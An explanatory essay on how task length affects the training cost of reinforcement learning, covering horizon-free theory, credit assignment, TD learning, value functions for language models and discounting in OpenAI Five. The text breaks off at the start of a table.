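In 2018 nobody knew whether a task with ten times as many steps must take more attempts to learn. Jiang and Agarwal (2018), in *Open Problem*, pointed out that long tasks were very hard in practice, yet the best mathematical guarantees depended on length only superficially. They suspected that technical assumptions had hidden the difficulty, and they asked whether anyone could prove, without those assumptions, that longer tasks need more attempts. Later papers treat this as a conjecture that the number of episodes must grow at least as fast as some power of T, the number of steps in an episode. (Theorists usually write H for this number, but H already stands for Cotra's effective horizon length.) The conjecture is false, although that matters less for the cost of training than one might expect.

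### How theorists removed the length of the task

The theorems concern an environment with S possible situations, or *states*, and A possible actions. The learner can always see which state it is in. The total reward in an episode never exceeds 1. The aim is to find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible.

If every episode ended after one action, this would be a *contextual bandit*, in which the learner sees a state, picks an action and gets its reward at once. Even then, no algorithm can guarantee success with fewer than about SA/ε² episodes, because it has to try each action in each state often enough to average out luck. The open question was how many more episodes the learner needs when each episode is long.

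Task length adds very little to the number of attempts needed. In 2020, Wang and colleagues proved that the number of episodes need grow only with the logarithm of the task length T, though their algorithm was far too slow to run. In *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, Zhang, Ji and Du (2021) found an efficient algorithm that comes close to the number of episodes a bandit problem needs. The algorithm records where each action has led from each state and uses those records to plan. It also adds a bonus to actions it has rarely tried, so that it explores them.

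The learner needs few extra attempts when episodes are longer because the rules are the same at every step. It passes through the same few states repeatedly, so a longer episode provides more data about each of them. Total reward also can't exceed 1, so the learner can't lose more reward in a longer episode.

Li and colleagues then removed the logarithm in 2021, but their bound grew exponentially with the number of states, S. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2022) reduced that growth to a power of S. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) matched the bandit figure in the term that dominates when ε is very small.

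| Year | Result | Episodes needed, leaving out constants and other logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Zhang and colleagues | (SA/ε² + S²A/ε) × log T |
| 2021 | Li and colleagues | (SA)^O(S)/ε⁵ |
| 2022 | Zhang and colleagues | S⁹A³/ε² |
| 2026 | Zhou and colleagues | SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε |
| – | Minimum for any algorithm | SA/ε² |

The logarithm in the 2021 bound already mattered little in practice. With ten states, two actions, an ε of 0.1 and one step per second, that bound gives about 16,000 episodes if each lasts a minute and 59,000 if each lasts a month. The 2026 bound gives 8 billion in both cases, because S⁸ is so large. With these numbers, the 2026 bound is lower only if the number of steps per episode has more than 800,000 digits. Both bounds are worst-case guarantees, and a real learner may need far fewer episodes. The later work settles the theoretical question of whether length by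 itself forces a learner to make more attempts.

### What the theorems assume

In these theorems, Zhou and colleagues assume that the learner already knows the reward for every action in every state, so it only has to discover where its actions lead, which is easier than what most learners face. The reward can still come all at once at the end of the episode, but it must depend only on the current state and action. A verdict on a finished report depends on the whole report, so to fit such a task into the theorem, the state would have to include all the text so far. S would then become enormous, because even two choices per step can produce 2^1,000 different histories over 1,000 steps.

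The rules also have to stay the same throughout the episode. If they can differ from step to step, the learner has T times as many facts to learn, so the number of episodes must grow in proportion to T. Building a house is closer to this case, since someone who practices pouring foundations learns little about wiring.

Other conventions make the growth look even steeper. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, gives T³ as the settled rate for problems whose states fit in a small table. Much of the difference comes from units. If the reward for each step can be as high as 1, the total can reach T, and keeping the error within ε is far harder than when the total is at most 1. This accounts for two of the three powers of T, and rules that change from step to step account for the third.

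Some results don't require a small table of states. *Horizon-Free Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2024) covers environments with too many states to list, if a limited number of features describes how they change. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025), a thesis, removes the dependence on T for learning from recorded data when the environment's true rules are on a finite list of candidates. It's hard to say whether running a company has either kind of structure.

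### Why a constant number of attempts is still expensive

Even if the number of attempts stays the same, the total number of steps grows in proportion to the length of each attempt. A million month-long attempts take 43,200 times as much experience as a million one-minute attempts. If the model does the same amount of computation per second in both cases, the computation grows by the same factor.

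Cotra's formula already assumes that longer tasks don't need more attempts, because the number of data points depends only on model size. The theorems therefore don't remove her multiplier. If the conjecture had been true, it would have been a reason to think her long-horizon estimates were too low.

The length of each attempt is already a practical problem. *KLong* (2026) describes training an agent on tasks that can take more than 12 hours each. That length made it infeasible to train on complete attempts from the start, so the time limit started short and increased in stages. At 12 hours per attempt, 1,000 successive updates would take 500 days.

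In the theorems' setting, a learner can also need less experience if the rules never change and a one-minute run reaches every state that matters. It can then learn the rules from such runs and use them to plan a month ahead. Whether real tasks allow this is the same question as whether short training carries over to long tasks.

### The digit experiment

The digit-naming experiment in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* shows how a longer horizon adds to the training a neural network needs. Hilton and colleagues varied the horizon h from 1 to 256 steps by setting the discount factor to γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1). At h = 1, γ is zero, so each guess gets credit only for its own result. At h = 256, γ is about 0.992.

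The algorithm, a form of *policy gradient*, estimates from a batch of experience how to change each parameter to raise the reward. The estimate is noisy, and Hilton and colleagues worked out how its variance should depend on h:

variance ≈ Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2)

Σ is the noise that would remain even with perfect credit assignment, and Π measures the noise from crediting a guess with points it did not affect. The bracket is 0 at h = 1, about 8 at h = 10 and 254 at h = 256, so for long horizons it is close to h. Averaging over twice as much data can offset a doubling of the variance, which is why the number of steps needed came close to a constant plus an amount proportional to h.

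The pattern held for networks from 1/64 to 8 times the standard size, though the fit was worse for short horizons and large networks. At the shortest horizons, the number of steps fell as h rose, which Hilton and colleagues attributed to poorly chosen training settings.

The constant can make a big difference to a forecast. Suppose the constant and the part that grows with the horizon are equal at h = 1,000. Increasing h from 1 to 1,000 then only doubles the training needed, whereas a strict multiplier would raise it a thousandfold. Increasing h to 10,000 multiplies the training by another 5.5. By then, training grows almost in proportion to the horizon, as Cotra's formula assumes.

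This agrees with the theorems more closely than it may seem to. If the total number of steps is proportional to h, then the number of stretches of length h is constant. In the experiment, the number of stretches falls as h grows when horizons are short, because part of the total is a fixed number of steps, which makes up fewer stretches when each one is longer.

Hilton and colleagues also compared whole tasks. To use computation efficiently, a model needed about 2,000 times as much training on a one-against-one version of Dota 2 as a model of the same size needed on digits with h = 1. Earlier work had found a factor of about 20 between small images and text. Hilton and colleagues think differences in horizon are a plausible explanation. But Dota 2 differs from naming digits in almost every other way too, so the factor of 2,000 doesn't measure the effect of a longer horizon alone.

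The digit task may overstate how much extra training a longer horizon requires, because later points there add only noise, whereas in a real task they would give the agent some information. It may also understate the amount, because even a random guess is right one time in ten. Tasks with rare rewards could need much more training than the formula suggests.

### When the only reward comes at the end

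*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the basic policy-gradient method in the case the digit experiment left out, where a neural network gets a single reward at the end of each attempt. The method multiplies this reward by a sum with one term for every action. Each term adds randomness, so the variance of the sum can grow in proportion to T, while the reward stays between 0 and 1. The number of attempts needed for each update can then also grow in proportion to T, or faster if the useful signal weakens on longer tasks.

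They measured the noise in two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged robot run, with all reward withheld until the last step. Their measure, the *noise scale*, is roughly the number of attempts one has to average to bring the random error down to the size of the signal.

| Task | 5 steps | 200 steps | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 13 | 533 | 41 times |
| Running robot | 144 | 4,032 | 28 times |

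The attempts were 40 times as long, so the noise grew roughly in proportion to length. If training takes the same number of updates, it needs about 28 to 41 times as many attempts. Each attempt is 40 times as long, so training needs about 1,100 to 1,600 times as many steps in total. The button task showed the same pattern.

This doesn't contradict the theorems, because their learner uses every step to improve its estimate of how the environment works, while the basic policy-gradient method gets only one number from each attempt. The need for extra attempts therefore comes partly from the method. Wei and colleagues found that learned value estimates helped most when attempts were scarce, and that on longer tasks they stayed useful at higher numbers of attempts. On the pendulum task, a method without value estimates overtook one that relied heavily on them once each update used 4 attempts for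 5-step episodes, 256 for 25-step episodes and about 65,000 for 200-step episodes.

Language models show similar noise. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) compares the growth of this noise to a random walk and links sudden bursts of it to the collapse of training runs. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) avoids this source of noise by randomly changing the model's parameters instead of relying on random actions. Each change lasts for a whole attempt, so a longer attempt doesn't add more random terms. Longer attempts can still make training harder, because their final scores may distinguish less well between good and bad changes.

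### How far ahead an agent has to look

None of this explains how an agent finds its first success. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) studies that problem. Its "effective horizon", which differs from Cotra's similarly named concept, is roughly how many steps ahead an agent must search before random play is good enough to judge the rest.

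In the worst case the search is hopeless. If only one sequence of actions earns a reward, a learner may have to try most of the A^T possible sequences. Laidlaw and colleagues define their measure with a simple algorithm that often does much better. At each step it tries every sequence of k actions and finishes the episode at random, repeating this m times per sequence. It keeps the first action of the sequence with the best average result and moves on to the next step. The total cost is

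steps of experience = T² × A^L, where L = k + log_A m

and L is the effective horizon. One factor of T is the length of each episode and the other comes from settling one step at a time. Even if L stays the same, the number of episodes in this bound therefore grows in proportion to T.

L depends much more on how rare success is than on how late the reward arrives. If only one sequence of actions earns any reward, L is about T. If every correct action earns a point, L is close to 1, even when all the points arrive at the end, because a good first move still raises the average score when the remaining moves are random.

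Random play can mislead, though. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) gives the example of a mountain race. A runner who takes the ridge path is certain to win if they choose the correct fork later, but the other fork ends in a chasm. A runner who takes the forest path wins three times in four, whatever they do later. If the later choice is random, the runner wins only half the time on the ridge, so the forest looks better. Looking two steps ahead shows that the ridge is better. Karwowski and Douglas also prove that retraining an agent on its own attempts improves its results, since it can then count on its later choices being better than random.

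To find out how often one step is enough, Laidlaw and colleagues built complete tables of states for 155 environments, mostly short sections of video games. In 104 of them, the action that looked best under random play was always the best action. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, solved 80 of those 104 and only 15 of the other 51. The researchers used the effective horizon to predict whether PPO would succeed, and were right 86% of the time. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. The formula gives at most about 180 million training steps for this task, compared with 10²⁵ in the worst case, and PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million.

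The measure was worse at predicting how much adding intermediate rewards would help. Its correlation with the actual change was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, another common algorithm, while an older measure reached 0.70 for DQN. The environments were deterministic and lasted at most 200 steps, and the measure doesn't account for an agent's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones.

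*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) addresses some of these limits. It adds randomness by making the agent repeat its previous action a quarter of the time, and it uses neural networks to estimate the results of random play. Its algorithm solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those where both failed.

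Random typing would never produce a working program, so the effective horizon of most office work is impractically long when training starts from random behavior. The search is much easier for a model that already succeeds sometimes. In the deterministic environments, the effective horizon also predicted how much PPO gained from starting with a policy trained on human play or on a similar game.

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) trained a language model that started with some ability but rarely completed the whole task. They chained school mathematics problems together, so that each answer fed into the next problem, and rewarded only the final answer. Success on a whole chain gets rapidly rarer as the chain gets longer. They prove that, under their assumptions, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the chain if training uses only full-length chains,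 but only as a power of the length if training starts with short chains and lengthens them gradually.

In their experiment, training only on five-problem chains didn't improve a small model's results on long chains. Starting with single problems and working up to five raised its accuracy on five-problem chains from 3.6% to 9.8%. But training on single problems alone helped little with longer chains. Before training, the model solved 83% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved 69% of two-problem chains, but it solved only 35%. Training on single problems raised its accuracy on two-problem chains to only 39%, while adding two-problem chains to the training raised it to 56%. The model could apparently learn some of the skills it lacked, such as keeping track of intermediate results, only from longer tasks.

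## Learning from value estimates before the outcome is known

The basic policy-gradient method gets one number from each attempt, while a value function can supply one at every step, because a sudden change in the expected return shows that something important has just happened. But the learner also has to train the value function, and the outcome of a long task is certain only at the end. Temporal-difference (TD) learning avoids waiting for the outcome by training each estimate on the next one.

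### Correcting one guess with the next

*Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, explains the method with the example of a driver who revises the expected journey time on the way home from work.

| Point on the drive | Minutes elapsed | Predicted minutes to go |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the office | 0 | 30 |
| Reaching the car, in rain | 5 | 35 |
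| Leaving the highway | 20 | 15 |
| Stuck behind a slow truck | 30 | 10 |
| Entering the home street | 40 | 3 |
| Arriving | 43 | 0 |

The value of each point is the expected time to go, and the reward for each leg is the number of minutes it takes. (A high value is bad news here, but the arithmetic is the same.) A *Monte Carlo* learner waits until the driver is home and then moves each estimate towards what actually happened:

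V(s) ← V(s) + α × [G − V(s)]

V(s) is the estimate for situation s, G is the return observed from s to the end, and α is the fraction of the gap between them to close. The driver expected 15 more minutes when leaving the highway, but the rest of the drive took 23. The error is 8 minutes, so if α is one half, the estimate rises to 19.

TD learning replaces the observed return with the next reward plus the next estimate:

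V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward for the step just taken, s′ is the situation it led to, and γ is the discount factor, which is 1 in this example. The quantity in brackets is the *TD error*. By the time the driver is stuck behind the truck, 10 minutes have passed since leaving the highway and the driver expects 10 more. The total is now 20 minutes instead of 15, so the TD error is 5 and the estimate for leaving the highway rises to 17.5. The driver can make this correction while still behind the truck. Training an estimate on a later estimate in this way is called *bootstrapping*.

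The next two TD errors are 3 and 0. Added to the 5, they make 8, which is the Monte Carlo error. The two totals always match if the estimates stay fixed during the episode and there is no discount. Unlike Monte Carlo, TD uses each error to correct only the estimate just before it, so the extra 3 minutes behind the truck don't affect the highway estimate until a later drive. If a task has a single reward at the end and every estimate starts at zero, the first episode changes only the last estimate, and the reward's effect moves back at most one step per episode after that.

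### Two answers from the same eight episodes

Another example from the textbook shows that the two methods can give different estimates no matter how many times a learner goes over its data. The data are eight episodes involving two situations, A and B. One episode starts in A, moves to B with no reward, and ends with no reward. The other seven start in B, and six of them end with a reward of 1.

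Both methods give B a value of 3/4, since six of the eight visits to B led to the reward. For A, Monte Carlo averages the returns that followed A. The only one was 0, so A gets a value of 0. TD gives A a value of 3/4, because A led to B with no reward on the way and B has a value of 3/4.

Monte Carlo's answer fits the recorded data perfectly. TD's answer would be right if the pattern in the data always held, with A always leading to B and B succeeding three times in four. It will predict new episodes better provided that what happens after B doesn't depend on how the learner got there. If arriving from A lowers the chance of success in B, the single failure was evidence of that, and TD loses this evidence by averaging the failure with the other outcomes.

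### The gain depends on how often paths cross

TD therefore saves data by combining what is learned about a situation from all the episodes that reach it, even if they began differently. In *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, Cheikhi and Russo (2023) calculated the size of this benefit for a learner with a large batch of episodes and a separate estimate for each situation.

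Their introductory example is a company testing 100 designs for a web page that leads to a checkout page. Suppose that 10,000 people see each design, 5% click through to checkout, and 2% of those buy. Each design then produces about 10 sales, and chance alone moves that number by about 32%. Monte Carlo estimates a design's value from those 10 sales. TD multiplies the design's own click rate, which comes from 500 clicks, by a purchase rate that comes from all 50,000 visits to the checkout page. Its error is about 5%, and Monte Carlo would need 35 times as many visitors to match it.

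Cheikhi and Russo prove that, with enough data, the squared error of TD divided by that of Monte Carlo equals a quantity they call the *inverse trajectory pooling coefficient*. For a given starting point, the coefficient is the average share of visits to each later situation that came through that starting point. The average gives more weight to situations that the learner often reaches and whose outcomes are very uncertain. The coefficient is about 0.03 in the web example. If episodes from different starting points never reach the same situation before the end, it is 1, and TD is no more accurate than Monte Carlo.

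TD helps even more when the goal is to tell which of two options is better. Cheikhi and Russo simulated a process with five possible situations at each step, up to 120 steps and 2,000 recorded episodes. At 120 steps, TD's squared error was about a fifth of Monte Carlo's for a single value, but up to 100 times smaller for the difference in value between two starting points. Monte Carlo's error in that difference grew in proportion to the number of steps, while TD's stayed the same. Once two paths reach a common situation, TD uses the same estimate for the rest of both, so any error in that estimate cancels when the learner subtracts one value from the other. TD's error in the difference therefore depends on how long the paths take to meet, rather than on the length of the whole task.

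Because a policy improves by comparing actions, this is the best available case for thinking that value estimates can remove the extra attempts that long tasks seem to require. It depends heavily on how the learner describes its situation. If the company records which design each visitor saw as part of the checkout situation, no two paths cross and the saving disappears entirely. If it leaves that out and one design attracts people who click but never buy, TD will overrate that design. A language model's situation is normally all the text so far, so two different drafts never reach the same situation, even if they contain the same idea. Any saving then depends on whether the network gives similar texts similar value estimates, which this theory doesn't cover.

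### Between one step and the whole episode

A learner doesn't have to choose between the next estimate and the final result. It can wait n steps, add up the rewards it actually received, and use an estimate for the rest:

n-step target = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ)

When n is 1, this is ordinary TD, and when n reaches the end of the episode, it is the Monte Carlo return. A larger n spreads information about rewards to earlier states faster and relies less on estimates that may be wrong, but it also makes each update depend on more chance events. Intermediate values of n often work best.

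TD(λ) takes a weighted average of all the n-step targets. Each target gets λ times the weight of the one before it, where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the average equals the one-step target, and at λ = 1 it equals the full return. At λ = 0.9 the weights are 10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on, and the targets extend ten steps ahead on average.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, applied the same blend to the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average choice in that situation. Their estimate is a sum of TD errors with shrinking weights:

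advantage ≈ δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

where δ₀ is the TD error for the step just taken, δ₁ the next one, and so on. For the driver leaving the highway, the TD errors were 5, 3 and 0. The estimate is 5 minutes at λ = 0, 6.5 at λ = 0.5, and 8 at λ = 1.

The choice of λ determines how quickly direct feedback fades. With γ at 0.99, a surprise 50 steps later counts for about 5% of its size if λ is 0.95, and 61% if λ is 1. At the lower λ, the learner depends on the value estimates having changed much earlier, in response to whatever led to the surprise.

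Schulman and colleagues consider bias a worse problem than noise, because more data will average out noise, but a learner with biased estimates can settle on a poor policy however much data it has. λ causes bias only when the value function is inaccurate, whereas the discount factor γ causes it even when the value function is perfect, and they found that the best λ was much lower than the best γ. With this method, simulated two-legged and four-legged robots learned to run, and the two-legged one also learned to stand up from the ground. The two-legged tasks took the equivalent of one to two weeks of real-time experience. That was a strong result in 2015, but the total doesn't show how much the value estimates reduced the experience needed.

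### Long delays and slow corrections

TD trains each value estimate on another estimate, which introduces bias while the estimates are still wrong. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that the number of updates TD needs to correct this bias can grow exponentially with the number of steps between an action and its reward.

A chain of situations with one reward at the end shows how this can happen. Suppose the learner sets each estimate to the plain average of all its targets so far. The early targets were all zero, and they keep the average low. For a situation 20 steps before the reward, the estimate needs hundreds of millions of episodes to get halfway to the correct value. With a constant α of 0.1, which lets old targets fade, it needs only about 200. A constant α therefore avoids the exponential delay, but it also means that the estimates never stop fluctuating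 with chance.

Monte Carlo methods avoid the lag, but a late reward adds noise to the estimate for every situation that might have come before it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that the number of such situations can also grow exponentially with the delay. Their method trains a network with a memory to predict the final return at every step, then gives the agent each change in the prediction as an immediate reward. In one of their test tasks, an agent can run away from a bomb for small immediate rewards, or first go to the bomb and try to defuse it for a 50% chance of 1,000 points at the end. Reaching the bomb raises an accurate prediction by up to 500 points, so the agent gets that credit immediately. An adjustment at the end makes the total match the true return, so the best policy stays the same.

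On this task and two similar ones, the method learned faster than both TD and Monte Carlo, and its lead over TD grew roughly exponentially with the delay. Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed these tasks to expose the weaknesses of TD and Monte Carlo. On 52 Atari games, adding the method to PPO gave higher final scores on 29 games and lower ones on 23. The improvement was clearest on four games the researchers picked for their delayed rewards. The network also had trouble with very long sequences, where early credit would be most useful.

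### A billion recorded steps

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data and bigger networks would overcome the problem. They studied *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the learner uses only a fixed set of recordings, without trying actions itself. Their four simulated robotics tasks were among the hardest in a public collection. In one, a robot arm moves eight cubes to set positions. In two others, it solves versions of the puzzle Lights Out by pressing buttons. In the last, a humanoid robot finds its way through a giant maze.

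For each task they generated up to one billion transitions (recorded steps), 1,000 times the usual amount. They also removed other likely causes of failure by giving the learner exact positions instead of camera images and dropping goals that were too unlike anything in the recordings.

Four standard methods still stopped improving, often far below full success. None solved all four tasks, and all failed completely on the eight-cube task. The same methods succeeded on versions with fewer objects, using data from the same scripts, so the recordings weren't the cause. Park and colleagues then made the networks up to 35 times larger. The largest had 591 million parameters and took eight days to train. The larger networks did better on some tasks but still couldn't master them, and sometimes did worse. Nine further sets of changes to the training, including different learning rates and network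 designs, made no substantial difference.

To find the cause, Park and colleagues built a task like a combination lock. It has a row of 256 to 4,096 states, each with two buttons. The correct button moves the agent one state forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start, so the agent has to know the correct button for every state. It loses a point at each step until it opens the lock. The researchers compared one-step and 64-step versions of DQN, a TD algorithm. Both versions have the same correct values to learn, but on the longest lock the one-step version has to pass information through a chain of 4,096 estimates, and the 64-step version through only 64.

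The one-step version's performance declined faster as the lock got longer. Its TD errors were about as small as those of the 64-step version, so each estimate agreed well with the next. But its estimates were much further from the true values, and the errors grew with distance from the end because small biases added up along the chain of estimates. If each link is off by a tenth of a point in the same direction, the first estimate on the longest lock is off by 410 points with one-step targets and by about 6 with 64-step targets. A larger network or a lower learning rate did little to fix this.

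Multi-step targets also helped on the robotics tasks. Park and colleagues changed only the number of steps in the targets of one standard method. On many of the tasks, the method then made better use of extra data and reached a higher final performance.

That wasn't enough for the eight cubes. Errors in value estimates can't be the only cause of the failures, because one of the four failed methods, a form of behaviour cloning, imitates the recordings and has no value function. Choosing the right action is also harder when the goal is far away, because the choice may depend on everything that has to happen later. Splitting the policy into a part that chooses a nearby subgoal and a part that reaches it made progress on the cubes possible.

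SHARSA, the paper's own method, shortens both chains. One network, trained by imitation, proposes several situations the robot might reach n steps from now. A value function trained on n-step targets picks the best one, and another imitating network chooses the actions to get there. SHARSA and a variant of it were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, with networks of the original size, but no method mastered all four with a billion transitions. SHARSA also assumes that the recorded behaviour is close to the best possible over any short stretch, although the variant relaxes this assumption somewhat.

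These results are strong evidence that one-step bootstrapping works poorly over long chains, but they come from fixed recordings, whereas an agent that can act will sometimes try an action it has overrated and find out that it was wrong. Park and colleagues also concede that some untested combination of settings might make the one-step version work, perhaps with a very large amount of computation. Either way, the length of the task still matters when an agent learns from a value function. Bootstrapping removes the wait for the final result but adds an error that can build up with every step, and multi-step targets reduce that error but require some waiting.

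### Why language models did without value functions

PPO, for some time the usual way to apply reinforcement learning to language models, trains a value network alongside the model. Several popular successors dropped that network. GRPO, for example, has the model write a group of answers to the same problem and compares each score with the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25. Before rescaling, every token in a right answer gets 0.75 credit and every token in a wrong one gets −0.25. The average estimates only the value of the starting point, not the value of any later step.

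Dropping the value network saves a lot of memory. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, estimate that the network needs 112 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters, which doubles the memory PPO uses. The simpler methods without a value network often worked about as well, which is odd if credit assignment matters as much as reinforcement learning theory suggests.

Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the value networks gave poor estimates. They trained models on school and competition mathematics, then checked these estimates by having the model finish each partial solution 256 times and counting how often it was right. For most of the training, the networks did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps, even though they looked well trained by the usual overall measure. They were also less accurate further into a solution, perhaps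 because the early steps resembled ones they had memorised and the later steps were more varied.

VinePPO estimates value without a value network. It returns to each step of a solution, has the model finish the problem nine times from there, and uses the share of correct answers as the value. A step's credit is how much it changes that share. Most steps changed the chance of success little or not at all, which suggests that methods like GRPO apply much of their training signal to text that made little or no difference. VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO and the other methods tested, and it matched PPO's best accuracy sooner than PPO did.

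| Model | Reduction in updates | Slowdown per update | Reduction in total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath, 1.1 billion parameters | 9 times | up to 5 times | 3.0 times |
| DeepSeekMath, 7 billion parameters | 2.8 times | up to 2 times | 1.5 times |

The time saved is a better measure of efficiency than the reduction in updates, because counting updates leaves out the extra text the model has to generate. Making nine attempts from each step of a ten-step solution means generating about as much text as 45 full solutions. Even so, training was faster overall with nine attempts per step than with one or three.

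VinePPO shows that better credit assignment is worth extra compute, but it doesn't shorten the feedback horizon, because each extra attempt runs to the end of the task. The compute it needs also grows with the square of the task's length, because a longer task has more steps to restart from and more left to do after each one. An agent that takes 100 turns would need 900 extra attempts, equivalent to about 450 full-length ones, to evaluate a single episode. It would also have to restart from earlier states, which many real environments don't allow. An accurate learned value function would need neither the extra attempts nor the restarts. Value estimates mattered more on the longer pendulum tasks that Wei and colleagues tested, so short mathematics problems may be the easiest place to do without a learned value function.

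Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar prediction in *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview Patel published in November 2025. He said that value functions did not play a prominent role at the time. He described a model that spends a thousand steps on an approach to a mathematics or programming problem and then concludes that it is unpromising. A value function could apply that conclusion to the model's original choice of approach, well before the model had any answer to grade.

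Patel raised an objection he recalled from DeepSeek's R1 paper, that a model can reach an intermediate point in so many ways that the value of that point may be too hard to learn. He added that in programming a wrong idea often comes before the right one. Sutskever replied that this might be difficult but wasn't beyond deep learning, and he fully expected value functions to come into use. He thought a model could learn the same things without them, only more slowly. He was more concerned that models generalise much worse than people do.

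For a forecast based on training computation, "more slowly" could still mean a large difference in the computation required. The factor of 1.5 to 3 that Kazemnejad and colleagues measured is much smaller than the thousandfold steps between Cotra's horizon ranges, but it comes from short problems. In Cheikhi and Russo's simulation, TD's advantage in comparing two options grew in proportion to the length of the task. Whether language models can get a similar benefit depends on whether their value networks can identify when two very different transcripts have reached the same point.

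## Discounting, and the agents that mastered Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Discounting is the easiest way to shorten a horizon, because the programmer only has to change one number, γ. A reward t steps away has the weight γ^t, which falls gradually as t grows, so the discount horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps is not a sharp cut-off. A reward three times that far away still counts for about 5% of its undiscounted value.

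### What a short horizon saves and what it hides

If the agent in the button task sees each point as it arrives but credits every press with all the points that follow it, judging the first press still takes about 4,000 episodes. Setting γ to 0.9, which gives a horizon of ten steps, reduces this to about 17 episodes because points from distant presses barely count toward the total.

The drawback is that discounting gives later effects less weight. An agent might have to choose between one point now and three points in 200 steps. At γ = 0.99, the three points are worth 0.40 now, so the agent takes the one point. At γ = 0.999, they are worth 2.46, so it waits. More training won't correct the first agent, because its choice already maximises the discounted sum of rewards.

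To be useful, discounting also needs existing intermediate rewards or good value estimates, because it removes late signals without supplying early ones. If the button task gave all its points at the end, a ten-step horizon would leave the first press with practically no credit.

### Planning less far ahead when data is scarce

An agent that plans over a shorter horizon can perform better even when it is judged on a longer one. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) explained why this happens when an agent estimates the rules of its environment from limited data and then plans as if those estimates were exact.

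Their explanation is overfitting, which means mistaking accidents of the data for real patterns. At γ = 0, only the policy of taking the highest immediate reward can be best, whatever the actions lead to. As γ rises, more policies could be best, depending on what the actions lead to. With ten states and two actions, the number goes from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies as γ approaches 1. With more candidates, a bad one is more likely to look best by luck.

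Jiang and colleagues turned this into a limit on how much return the agent loses. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, h is the horizon used for planning and h* is the true one, then

loss ≤ (h* − h) + 2h² × √(ln(2SA|Π| / δ) / 2n)

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, n is the number of samples of each action in each state, |Π| is the number of policies that could be best at horizon h, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, which shrinks as h approaches h*. The second is the loss from planning with wrong rules, which grows at least as fast as h². More data reduces only the second term, so the best planning horizon gets longer as data accumulates.

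The limit's numerical value is nearly useless. With ten states, two actions, a true horizon of 100 and 20 samples of each action, the limit is about 100 or more at every planning horizon, and the loss can't exceed 100 anyway. The experiments are better evidence. In 1,000 randomly generated environments with a true discount of 0.99, agents planned using 5 to 50 recorded episodes of ten steps each. The best planning discount rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below about 0.65, a horizon of less than three steps. However, random environments favour short horizons, because each action can lead to several different states and its effects fade quickly.

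The same pattern appeared with an exact simulator and a limited number of simulated runs. On a standard planning problem with episodes hundreds of steps long, the best search depth was always well short of the full episode, and it increased as the number of runs rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) later proved, in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, that TD learning with a reduced discount factor is equivalent to TD learning with the full discount factor, slightly larger rewards and a penalty on large value estimates. If the true discount factor is 0.99 and the learner uses 0.9, the penalty is 0.05 times the square of each estimate. In their experiments, the reduced discount factor helped most when data was scarce, when it covered the states evenly, and when recorded paths took a long time to spread across the environment. In small problems,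 keeping the full discount factor and adding an ordinary penalty on the size of the parameters worked about as well, so some of the benefit of a short horizon is available without heavily discounting later rewards.

*On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the idea to learning from fixed recordings. There, a lower discount factor acts like pessimism about whatever the data leaves uncertain, and more pessimism is needed when the dataset is small or patchy. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method that varies the horizon by situation, planning further ahead where the agent's learned model is more accurate.

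### OpenAI Five

OpenAI had a great deal of data and very long episodes. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight over a map, gather gold and experience, and try to destroy a building in the other team's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, acted every 0.133 seconds, or about 20,000 times a game. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, convert the discount into game time:

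discount horizon in seconds = 0.133 / (1 − γ)

A γ of about 0.9993 gives a horizon of 180 seconds, which OpenAI used in many of its experiments. In the main run, the horizon started at 60 seconds and ended at 840. Jiang and colleagues' argument supports lengthening the horizon as experience accumulates, although OpenAI chose its settings by trial and error.

| Discount horizon | Weight of a reward 10 minutes later | Weight of a reward 45 minutes later |
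|---|---|---|
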